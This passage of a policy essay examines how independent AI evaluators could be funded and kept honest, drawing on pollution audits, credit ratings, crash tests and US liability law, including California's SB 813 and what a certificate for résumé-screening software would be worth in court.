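Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With a higher fee but no re-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and still sell the factory a good report. With re-checks but no random assignment, an auditor could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. With random assignment at the old price, the auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements. The old limit of three years with one client had evidently not been enough, which matters because plans for AI often include rotation.

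Re-checks deter false reports more than the 20% rate might suggest, because each auditor files many reports. If an auditor falsifies ten, and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance of at least one re-check is 89%. AI evaluations should be easier to re-check than factory emissions, which can change in ten days. A second team that runs the same version of a résumé screener on the same test items should get almost exactly the same score. Repeating the test would expose an evaluator who misreports a score, but not one who has chosen a bad test.

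Pollution auditors also had an agreed list of pollutants, standard instruments and fixed legal limits. The factories had no right to refuse an audit, while most AI developers can still refuse an evaluation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that how auditors are paid and checked affects their honesty, but weaker evidence that the same reforms would work for AI.

### Credit ratings and crash tests

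Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it, much as a Gujarat factory paid its auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

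Another possible explanation is that companies that bring an agency a lot of business are harder to rate. A study by Griffin and Tang partly avoids this problem by looking inside a single agency. It found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged securities backed by bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, which issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's staff could apparently see risks that its published ratings did not fully reflect.

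Reforms have mostly let companies keep choosing and paying their own evaluators. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which bond issuers had to pay for ratings upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the result, but it could still take its next bond to another rating agency. After the energy company Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but that did not become law.

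Charging investors has its own problems. Once a rating becomes known, people who never paid for it can use it, so it is hard to collect enough money. An investor who already owns a bond may also prefer a flattering rating. Charging employers who bought résumé software would raise much the same problems. An employer could benefit from a published fairness score without helping to pay for it, and one already using the software might not want proof that it had been rejecting applicants unfairly.

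Insurers solved the collection problem for crash tests by jointly funding IIHS. They have a direct interest in accurate ratings because they pay when their customers are hurt or when someone sues. Carmakers have no fee to withhold, and they can't refuse to supply a car because IIHS buys its cars from dealers. This removes the two main ways a factory in Gujarat could influence its auditor.

However, an insurer cares mainly about harm it has to pay for. Crashes produce claims, but wrongful rejections by résumé software seldom do, so insurers would have little reason to pay for testing the software for them. They might pay for tests of AI that controls machinery or handles payments, where failures cause obvious losses.

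### Who could press an AI evaluator

Every source of money gives somebody influence, though through different channels.

| Who pays | Who could press the evaluator | How |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a fee | The developer under test | By hiring someone more lenient next time |
| Members of a consortium, through dues | The largest members | By voting for easier tests or threatening to leave |
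| Buyers or insurers | The largest customers | By limiting tests to their own losses, or keeping bad results private |
| Charitable donors | Donors with investments in AI or strong views about it | By not renewing a grant |
| The government | Politicians and those who lobby them | By cutting the budget or changing the priorities |
| All developers, through a levy | Whoever controls the common fund | By choosing the evaluators or writing their rules |

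**Developer fees.** In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be preferable, but that neither exists yet.

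Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so a harsh report could damage two business relationships. Accenture has many other clients and a reputation to protect, which should help keep its evaluation honest. But Arthur Andersen had both too, and it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

**Membership dues.** The German inspection bodies known as TÜV were first funded by their members. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The members had good reason to want strict inspections because they owned the boilers. An AI developer in a consortium such as MLCommons has less reason, since most of the harm from a bad chatbot falls on other people.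 But dues spread the cost, so the evaluator can survive one member's departure.

**Buyers and insurers.** Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, expects large customers, investors and insurers to demand audits of AI companies. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a business that relies on an unaudited model. Kahn reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, has already given AVERI money. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI failures are harder to insure than car crashes because they could hit many policyholders at once. They want clear liability laws so that developers have a financial reason to seek evaluation.

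Philanthropic donors currently support some of the best-known evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could escape their developers' control, reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million target meant to cover 14 staff for two years.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, whereas AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees below executive level. Brundage argues that these donors know what goes on inside the companies and want more accountability. That may be true, but many of them probably own shares whose value an unfavourable evaluation could reduce.

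The same conflict can arise indirectly, through an evaluator's donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator whose father has invested in the company under test and funds the evaluation through his charity. He objects that an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Publishing the donors' names would not solve this unless the evaluator also published the donors' investments.

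A donation also can't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. METR uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies, and a developer could stop providing it or not invite METR back. Bak-Coleman lists future access as a source of pressure, along with job offers to individual evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Refusing company money may therefore not be enough to earn trust, although personal ties are not evidence that any particular report was biased.

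**Public budgets.** NIST's face recognition programme has no need to please the companies it ranks, but the 2025 government shutdown stopped it. A government evaluator may also have too little money. Press reports put the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's office for testing advanced AI, at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. METR raised more than twice that amount in half a year. A multi-year appropriation would protect a public evaluator better than an annual one, although a later legislature could still reverse it.

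### When one company pays for the whole market's test

In the story by McGregor and Hostetler, G-Corp pays its auditor a small premium, which funds a test that the whole market uses, and G-Corp gains a lead in performance by being first. An authority might get started this way without a law. Everyone benefits from a shared test, so each company would prefer that somebody else paid for it, but G-Corp pays because it expects to gain more than its rivals.

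G-Corp's advantage could come from the choice of test even if the auditor measured every product honestly. Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply for a job, and 50 are suitable in the first group and 30 in the second. Software that makes no errors accepts exactly those people, so it passes a test that requires equal error rates but fails one that requires equal acceptance rates. Software that accepts 40 from each group passes the second test, but it has to reject at least ten suitable people from the first group and accept at least ten unsuitable people from the second. If G-Corp built its product for equal error rates and N-Corp for equal acceptance rates, whichever company pays for the standard can win the market.

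The premium also leaves the authority without a long-term income, because a small extra payment on one audit won't cover the yearly cost of new résumés. If each vendor then pays for its own rating, the authority depends on vendors' fees, as the auditors in Gujarat did. N-Corp could also pay a different auditor to set up a rival standard. Vendors could then choose whichever authority rated them higher, as bond issuers can choose between credit-rating agencies.

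McGregor and Hostetler's precedent, Underwriters Laboratories, suggests that an evaluator can charge the companies it tests and stay credible. Fire insurers backed it in its early years, and it has since charged manufacturers for tests without losing its reputation. But outsiders can discover that a power adapter was tested leniently, because another laboratory can test the same adapter and a faulty one may start a fire. They would find it much harder to catch a lenient AI evaluation authority that kept its test items secret and measured a harm that nobody reports.

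The auditor could more safely accept G-Corp's money if it treated it as a start-up grant. It could publish the amount, let other vendors and applicants' representatives help choose the measure of fairness, and keep ownership of the data, which Epoch AI did not do with the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned. It could also delay G-Corp's first published rating until it had collected new test items without G-Corp's money. These terms would make the deal less attractive to G-Corp, which might then decide not to pay.

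### Plans for a common fund

A common fund collects money from many developers and decides who evaluates each one. Koivula and Tlaie proposed such a fund, the AI Assessment Fund, in July 2025. They suggested that leading companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated the contributions at about $10 million to $50 million, based on top companies' capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compared this to the average audit fees of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms.

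The fund would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors who pool money can break antitrust law. Assessors would have to meet published criteria, switch to assessing a different company after a set period, and have a protected way to report attempted interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would bring the founders together and provide the initial funding.

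Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company would pay much less than a rival with its own data centres, because it owns far fewer machines, even if their models were equally powerful. Basing the contributions on all spending on computing, whether the computers are bought or rented, would be fairer.

In its policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) called on governments to fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, such as a common industry fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. To counter "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator, the framework suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes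 are high.

This comes close to the system in Gujarat, except that engineering colleges there checked whether an auditor's numbers were right. A well-argued report could earn a high rating for rigorous public reasoning and still rest on a bad measurement. An agency would do better to rate evaluators partly on re-checks of their measurements.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture three months later did not follow the framework's preferred model, since Anthropic both chose and paid its evaluator. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, because there was no fund to pay into and waiting for one would have meant no evaluation of this kind in the meantime. Still, the deal gives Accenture a reason to prefer the present arrangement. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI's proposal would make direct hiring normal by letting developers hire their own auditors. Fathom has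 its own position to defend, since it campaigns for government-licensed evaluators and has given money to AVERI.

The most detailed plan for neutral assignment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. It proposes a federal clearinghouse between AI developers and private auditors, which would accredit the auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay the clearinghouse a fee, and it would decide which auditor examined which company. The fee would also help new audit firms enter the market.

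Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to having an agency do all the testing itself. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have newly limited federal agencies' independence and expertise, and that Congress should therefore give agencies a strong role in overseeing private evaluators. But the clearinghouse would be open to political pressure. An administration that disliked a developer could assign it the harshest auditor, unless the law required a random draw that outsiders could check.

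Another weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so developers that expect poor results can stay out, as they can with AILuminate. Joining would have to bring something valuable, such as access to government contracts or cheaper insurance. In Gujarat the law required the audits, but about 30% of the factories in the study still submitted no report in a given year.

### A levy for résumé software

A levy to fund an authority with ten staff might need to raise about $5.5 million a year. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including all other running costs. At that rate, ten staff would cost $4.6 million a year. The other $900,000 would cover 5,000 new résumés at $100 each ($500,000) and a second team to re-check a fifth of the authority's evaluations ($400,000).

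If 50 vendors together sold $2.2 billion of résumé software a year, a levy of 0.25% of sales would cover this budget. The market and the price of a résumé are invented, but the comparison with an equal fee holds for any market with a few large vendors and many small ones.

| Vendor | Yearly sales | Equal fee | Levy of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $4 million | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| Large | $440 million | $110,000 | $1.1 million |

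The equal fee would take 2.75% of the small vendor's sales, which might be enough to drive it out of the market. The levy avoids that, but one company would supply a fifth of the authority's income. If payment were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave, and if it did, the authority would lose more than it spends on two of its ten staff. A legal duty to pay would remove the threat. A reserve equal to one year's budget would at least give the authority time to replace the money.

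A fixed percentage of sales also gives the authority a stake in the industry's success. If a critical report cut sales of résumé software by 10%, the authority would lose $550,000. The fund can avoid this by setting the budget first and adjusting the percentage each year to cover it.

### Cost, capture and specialist knowledge

The levy in the example is small compared with vendors' sales, and Koivula and Tlaie's is tiny compared with what large AI companies spend on data centres. Qualified auditors may be harder to find than money. The Fortune report on AVERI notes that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge to audit AI, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that a proposal for governing advanced AI relies on a body of certified assessors that doesn't exist yet and would take years to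 build up.

A reliable income would help with this, because people are more likely to train for work that pays steadily. In Gujarat, once the fee covered the cost of an honest audit, more auditors volunteered than the new system could use, although the state already had certified auditors. Brundage suggests building teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. A government could also begin by testing a narrow product such as résumé software, which requires expertise that is easier to find than the expertise needed to test whether a leading model could help make a weapon.

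Capture is harder to deal with. When each developer pays its own evaluator, a lenient one may affect only its own clients, but a common fund gives the whole industry a single board to influence. Koivula and Tlaie's plan carries this risk from the start because an association of developers would provide the initial funding. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

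A fund can limit its board's influence by using a published formula to set each contribution and a public lottery to match evaluators with developers. The board would still decide what evaluators measure and who qualifies for the lottery, so developers should not hold a majority on it. Publishing the re-check results would let outsiders see whether the evaluators' scores were accurate.

Developers can reasonably object that a randomly chosen evaluator may not understand their product. Fathom summarises guidance from OpenAI that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and computing budget it is given. An evaluator who sets these up badly could miss a dangerous ability or give a good product a poor score. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that long partnerships between an assessor and a company can be efficient, but favour rotation because such partnerships can also make the assessor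 dependent on the company.

Random assignment can take expertise into account. Gujarat had separate classes of auditor for its most polluting factories and for the less polluting ones in the experiment, and the researchers drew only from auditors certified for the factories they would visit. An AI fund could likewise draw separately from evaluators who know hiring software and those who know medical software. A new evaluator could also work beside the old one for a few months. The developer could submit written setup instructions for its product, and the evaluator would publish them with the score.

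Changing evaluators wastes more expertise for some tests than for others. When an authority runs the same program on the same secret résumés for every vendor, most of the specialist knowledge is already in the test, so a competent newcomer can run it. An open-ended search for dangerous behaviour depends far more on the evaluator's experience with the model being tested. For such searches, the fund might let an experienced team stay longer and assign a second team at random to repeat part of its work.

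## What a certificate is worth as evidence of due diligence

In most US courts, a certificate from an evaluation authority would be evidence that a developer had taken care, but it would not decide the case. McGregor and Hostetler were therefore about right to claim only that a pass could "perhaps" help a developer who is sued. California wrote much the same position into law in September 2026, after legislators dropped a plan to give certified products far stronger protection. A certificate would help least in discrimination suits, the kind that résumé software is most likely to face, because an employer can discriminate unlawfully without being careless.

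### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused them harm. "Due diligence" here means roughly the same as reasonable care.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

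B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a medical chatbot has a 2% chance of containing a fault that will do $5 million of damage, and an outside test costing $40,000 would catch half of such faults. The test prevents an expected loss of $50,000, so skipping it would be careless. A second test at the same price that caught only a tenth of the remaining faults would prevent an expected loss of $5,000, and the developer could reasonably do without it. Courts seldom have real numbers to put into the formula, but it explains why reasonable care does not mean testing for everything.

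A claimant can also bring a product liability case, which concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct. The claimant has to show that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the harm. A manufacturer can then be liable however careful it was. In practice, claims about design often depend on whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which overlaps with the question of negligence. Courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI.

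A certificate can help a developer in both kinds of case, but for different reasons. Paying for a serious outside test shows care, even if the test missed the fault. The score is also evidence about the product itself, but only if the test measured the right thing.

### Evidence, but not conclusive

The best-known US case on industry standards is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Tugboat companies had not generally adopted radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to take an obvious precaution and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

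Following industry practice can still help a defendant. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver who had crashed his pickup argued that Toyota should have made electronic stability control standard. The jury found for Toyota. California's Supreme Court held that the jury could hear that no competitor had made it standard, because this could bear on whether the design struck a reasonable balance between safety and cost. The court did not accept industry custom as a defence in itself.

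Courts generally treat a safety listing, such as UL's, the same way, but some states are stricter. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a $2.5 million verdict for a worker who fell through a scaffold, although the trial judge had not let the jury hear that the scaffold met industry safety standards. In a similar Pennsylvania case, a jury might never hear about an AI developer's certificate.

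### Statutes that give more

Legislatures can give compliance more legal weight by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some liability if it has met a stated condition. The protection varies greatly in strength.

| Type of protection | US example | How a claimant can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards | By showing that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information |
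| Affirmative defence | Ohio protects a company from certain claims over a data breach if its security programme follows a recognised framework | By defeating the company's proof that it followed the framework |
| Immunity | Federal law protects makers of vaccines and medicines used in declared emergencies | By proving wilful misconduct; others can apply to a compensation fund |

The US Supreme Court's decisions on medical devices show that a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits can depend on how thoroughly its product was reviewed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared as similar to devices already on sale, a review that took 20 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked claims over a heart catheter that had gone through the FDA's full approval process, which took an average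 of 1,200 hours. The Court was interpreting a statute, and a federal agency had done the reviewing, so these cases do not give private AI certificates similar force. But legislators could sensibly apply the same principle and give a shallow test less legal weight than a thorough one.

### What became of California's SB 813

California considered three of these approaches within 18 months. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers. Certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

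The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as near total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer, because the defence covered anyone sued over the certified product. A business using the software would also have had a reason not to look for faults, since knowing about them might help prove intent.

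In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. A claimant could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This may have been a small concession to developers, since a claimant alleging negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The presumption would have mattered more if judges had demanded unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

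Legislators removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill in January 2026, according to the successive versions in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 813* (2026). The governor signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a state agency then has a year to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

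This changes little for California courts. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that a company could already point to its compliance with a good standard, and that a court could already reject a bad one. The new clause also applies to the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result, so a claimant could use an unfavourable audit against the developer. The clause has no practical effect until the agency identifies standards.

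A score from an evaluation authority may not count as a covered audit, which the law defines as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A score on 10,000 secret résumés would probably have to be part of a wider review to qualify. A court could still consider the score as ordinary evidence.

The law could also put developers without a certificate at a disadvantage. BSA, a software industry group, warned that the law might create an expectation that companies need a state-designated verifier even where other safeguards would suit them better. The law does not require anyone to hire a verifier, and it does not create liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard. But a claimant might argue that a careful developer would have paid for a test. That argument would become stronger as tests became cheaper and more common, as Hand's formula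 implies.

### Texas and the federal drafts

Texas's 2025 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The company does not need an outside certificate. The defence is narrow because only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and it would not stop a rejected applicant from suing under ordinary discrimination law.

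Connecticut authorised a voluntary verification pilot in May 2026. Fathom says companies that take part earn a trusted market signal. It still hopes "legal clarity" and access to insurance will persuade companies to join voluntary schemes for ordinary harms, but it now thinks verification should be compulsory where the danger is catastrophic.

The main proposals in Congress would protect the evaluator more than the developer. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would have made licensed verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that developers would have remained exposed to product liability claims and other common-law remedies. California's first plan would instead have shielded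 the developer of a certified product.

The draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Like the draft, it would give licensed verifiers broad immunity, but it would also create a narrow federal right to sue them, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The bill was pending in a House committee in September, and Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious federal bills on advanced AI as of 4 December. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

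Other proposals would make developers easier to sue, which would give them more reason to collect proof of careful testing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a duty to design advanced AI with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but had published no text by mid-September. A House Democrat later released draft legislation to help people harmed by AI claim damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

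### A certified résumé screener in court

A rejected job applicant would normally sue for discrimination, not negligence. US law forbids intentional discrimination and also restricts neutral-looking practices that screen out one group much more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that good intentions do not excuse such a practice. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

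Suppose a woman in California applies to be a warehouse supervisor, and a certified screening tool rejects her. The tool has passed 240 of 800 male applicants (30%) but only 40 of 200 female applicants (20%). Women's pass rate is two-thirds of men's, below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies adopted as a warning sign in 1978. The difference is about 2.8 standard errors, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 times. The employer shows the court the tool's certificate, which states that error rates do not differ significantly between men and women.

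| | What the authority tested | What the lawsuit concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1 | 3.4, which uses a newer language model |
| Use | Ranking applicants for nursing jobs | Rejecting applicants for warehouse jobs |
| Groups | Men and women, with all races combined | A Black woman |
| Date | March | November |
| Measure | Error rates | Pass rates |

The change of version alone could make the certificate nearly worthless. The vendor might show that 3.1 and 3.4 give the same answers on almost every résumé, but it would have to run that comparison. Without records of which version the employer was using on the day, nobody could establish a mismatch.

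The change of use is just as serious. Most applicants for nursing jobs are women, and their résumés may be worded very differently from those of people who have run warehouses. A tool that treats female nurses fairly might still undervalue a woman's experience in a job done mostly by men. The employer also let the tool reject people, although the authority had tested it only for ranking. A recruiter might have noticed a good applicant at the bottom of a ranked list, but might never see one the tool had rejected.

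The certificate provides even less information about Black women. If the test set contained only 150 of their résumés, the system's error rate for them would have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points, so the authority could easily have missed a large difference. Publishing results for every combination of groups would help claimants and employers, but it would use up the secret test much faster.

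Even a recent, accurate certificate for the right version might not answer the claim, because a tool with equal error rates for men and women can still pass them at different rates. The employer would argue that the answer key correctly marks fewer women as suitable. The applicant could reply that the key reflects earlier recruiters' prejudices.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have treated evidence of anti-bias testing, or its absence, as relevant to discrimination claims over automated decisions. They refer to the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them. The employer in this example would do better with a weaker certificate for the right job and its own monthly check of pass rates than with an excellent certificate for nurses.

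The vendor can also be sued, as Workday was. California's abandoned safe harbour would not have helped either company, because it covered only personal injury and property damage, not the loss of a job.

### Whether the claimant may see the test

The applicant will want to know what the authority asked and how it marked the answers. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and can subpoena them from outsiders. A judge can protect confidential material by limiting access to lawyers and experts who promise not to pass it on.

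That works well for a trade secret that only one side wants to keep from the other. A withheld test is harder to protect because the vendor must not see it either. If the applicant's expert finds 40 wrongly marked résumés, the vendor will want its own expert to examine them, and the test may then reach the company the authority most needs to hide it from. Even if both experts keep their promises, every lawsuit increases the number of people who have read the items.

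The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). A union wanted to see an aptitude test its members had failed so that it could challenge the company's promotion decisions. The company feared the questions would leak, but was willing to show them to a psychologist chosen by the union. The Court ruled that the labour board should not have ordered the company to hand the test directly to the union. The decision concerned labour law, but a judge could use the same solution for an evaluation authority.

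Besides reading the items, a neutral expert could run the archived version of the tool on the secret résumés inside an enclave, calculate error rates for the applicant's group, and change the names on some résumés to see whether the tool's answers changed. Both sides would receive the findings but not the items.

If the applicant's own expert needs to see résumés, the authority could release a random sample and then retire it. If 5% of the 10,000 résumés were marked wrongly, the expert would find about 25 errors in a sample of 500. At the invented price of $100 a résumé, replacing the sample would cost $50,000, which is expensive for one lawsuit but much less than the $1 million it would cost to replace the whole pool. The court could make the party relying on the certificate pay.

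A judge might give a certificate little weight, or exclude it, if the authority that issued it refused all inspection. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have assessed scientific evidence partly by asking whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it and how often it goes wrong. An authority can meet much of this standard by publishing its sampling method, scoring rules and margins of error. Because it can't let the public check individual answers, it needs outside experts to check them before any dispute begins, more than an ordinary laboratory does.

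The applicant may not need the secret test to prove her main claim. The employer's records show whom the tool rejected, and the court can order the vendor to let her expert try new résumés on the tool. She would need to inspect the test mainly to challenge the certificate. Secrecy therefore harms applicants most where the law makes a certificate decisive, because they then have to rebut evidence they can't examine.

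The authority also has to keep enough evidence for someone to examine years later, including the test items, the product's answers and the exact version tested. The first version of SB 813 required certifiers to keep their documents for ten years. These records would show how often a product had failed before it passed. A developer whose product failed 12 times because of bias against women would find it hard to claim that it did not know about the problem.

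### When the evaluator is the defendant

People who trusted a certificate may also sue the body that issued it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman said she had slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. She sued the publisher, arguing that it had either not examined the shoes or done so carelessly. A California appeal court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead, because the publisher had lent its seal for its own profit and encouraged shoppers to rely on it. But the court refused to make the publisher liable without fault, as a manufacturer can be.

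Testing laboratories have faced similar claims. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware refused to rule out UL's liability to a man injured when a fire extinguisher exploded, because a jury might find that UL had been careless in approving the design.

A rejected applicant would have a weaker claim than either of these people. Mrs Hanberry saw the seal and bought the shoes, whereas the applicant never saw the certificate and had no say in which software the employer bought. The applicant also lost an opportunity rather than suffering a physical injury, and US courts are more reluctant to award damages for careless statements that cause only financial loss. The employer would have a better claim because it relied on the certificate, unless its contract with the authority excluded such claims.

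The litigation over French breast implants shows how the scope of an evaluator's task affects its liability. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under European rules. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

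A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine a manufacturer's business records, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. National law would decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim later that year. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by thousands of women.

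An AI evaluator could face the same dispute if a developer supplied a specially prepared version for the test. The evaluator might answer that it had agreed only to test the version it received. The users might reply that the evaluator could easily have suspected a mismatch and checked for one. The evaluator could avoid this uncertainty by stating on the certificate whether it had compared the tested version with the one on sale.

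The immunity in the federal drafts would remove most of this risk. The argument for it is that a small evaluator could not survive one large claim. Without immunity, an authority with a yearly budget of $5.5 million would have to buy expensive insurance or refuse to test the riskiest products, which most need testing. But immunity removes a reason to be careful. Licensing could provide another if the regulator re-checked the evaluator's work and revoked licences for carelessness. Limited liability backed by compulsory insurance would keep more of the original incentive.

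In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups asked for a framework that would expose AI auditors to legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. It would make little sense to give courts less reason to trust certificates as they start to see more of them.

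### Whether certification should bring legal protection

Supporters of protection argue that firms need a reward for volunteering because testing costs money and can reveal embarrassing faults. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the first version of SB 813 wrote that it would encourage companies to find and reduce foreseeable risks while giving them legal certainty. Small developers might gain most, since one lawsuit could ruin them even if they won. A fixed standard would also let them know in advance how much testing was enough, whereas a negligence verdict comes years after they have decided how much to do.

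The Judiciary Committee's main objection was that immunity would remove the incentive to take care and leave injured people without compensation. It also suggested that certifiers competing for business might lower their standards. The strength of the protection could affect which certifier a developer chooses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects lawsuits over its product to cost $500,000. It can choose a strict evaluator, with a 60% chance of passing, or a lenient one, with a 95% chance. Under full immunity, a pass from either saves the whole $500,000. If a pass is only evidence, assume that the strict evaluator's certificate saves $200,000 because courts respect it more, while the lenient evaluator's certificate saves $25,000.

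| Legal effect of a pass | Expected saving with the strict evaluator | Expected saving with the lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $300,000 | $475,000 |
| Evidence only | $120,000 | $23,750 |

A developer is better off with a lenient evaluator if a certificate grants immunity, but with a strict one if the certificate counts as evidence and courts can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. If judges and juries gave every certificate the same weight, the developer would choose the lenient evaluator under either rule. Supporters of immunity can reply that random assignment would remove the choice, and that a regulator could set a minimum standard. Both replies are reasonable, but the first version of SB 813 did not provide for random assignment, and it barred the attorney general from modifying a certifier's plan.

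Legislators could pair protection with a compensation fund so that injured people are not left with nothing. The United States has done this for childhood vaccines since the 1980s. Injuries are paid for by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A similar fund might work for injuries caused by certified medical AI, where doctors can often identify the harm. It would be much harder to run for résumé software, because most people it wrongly rejects never learn that they have a claim.

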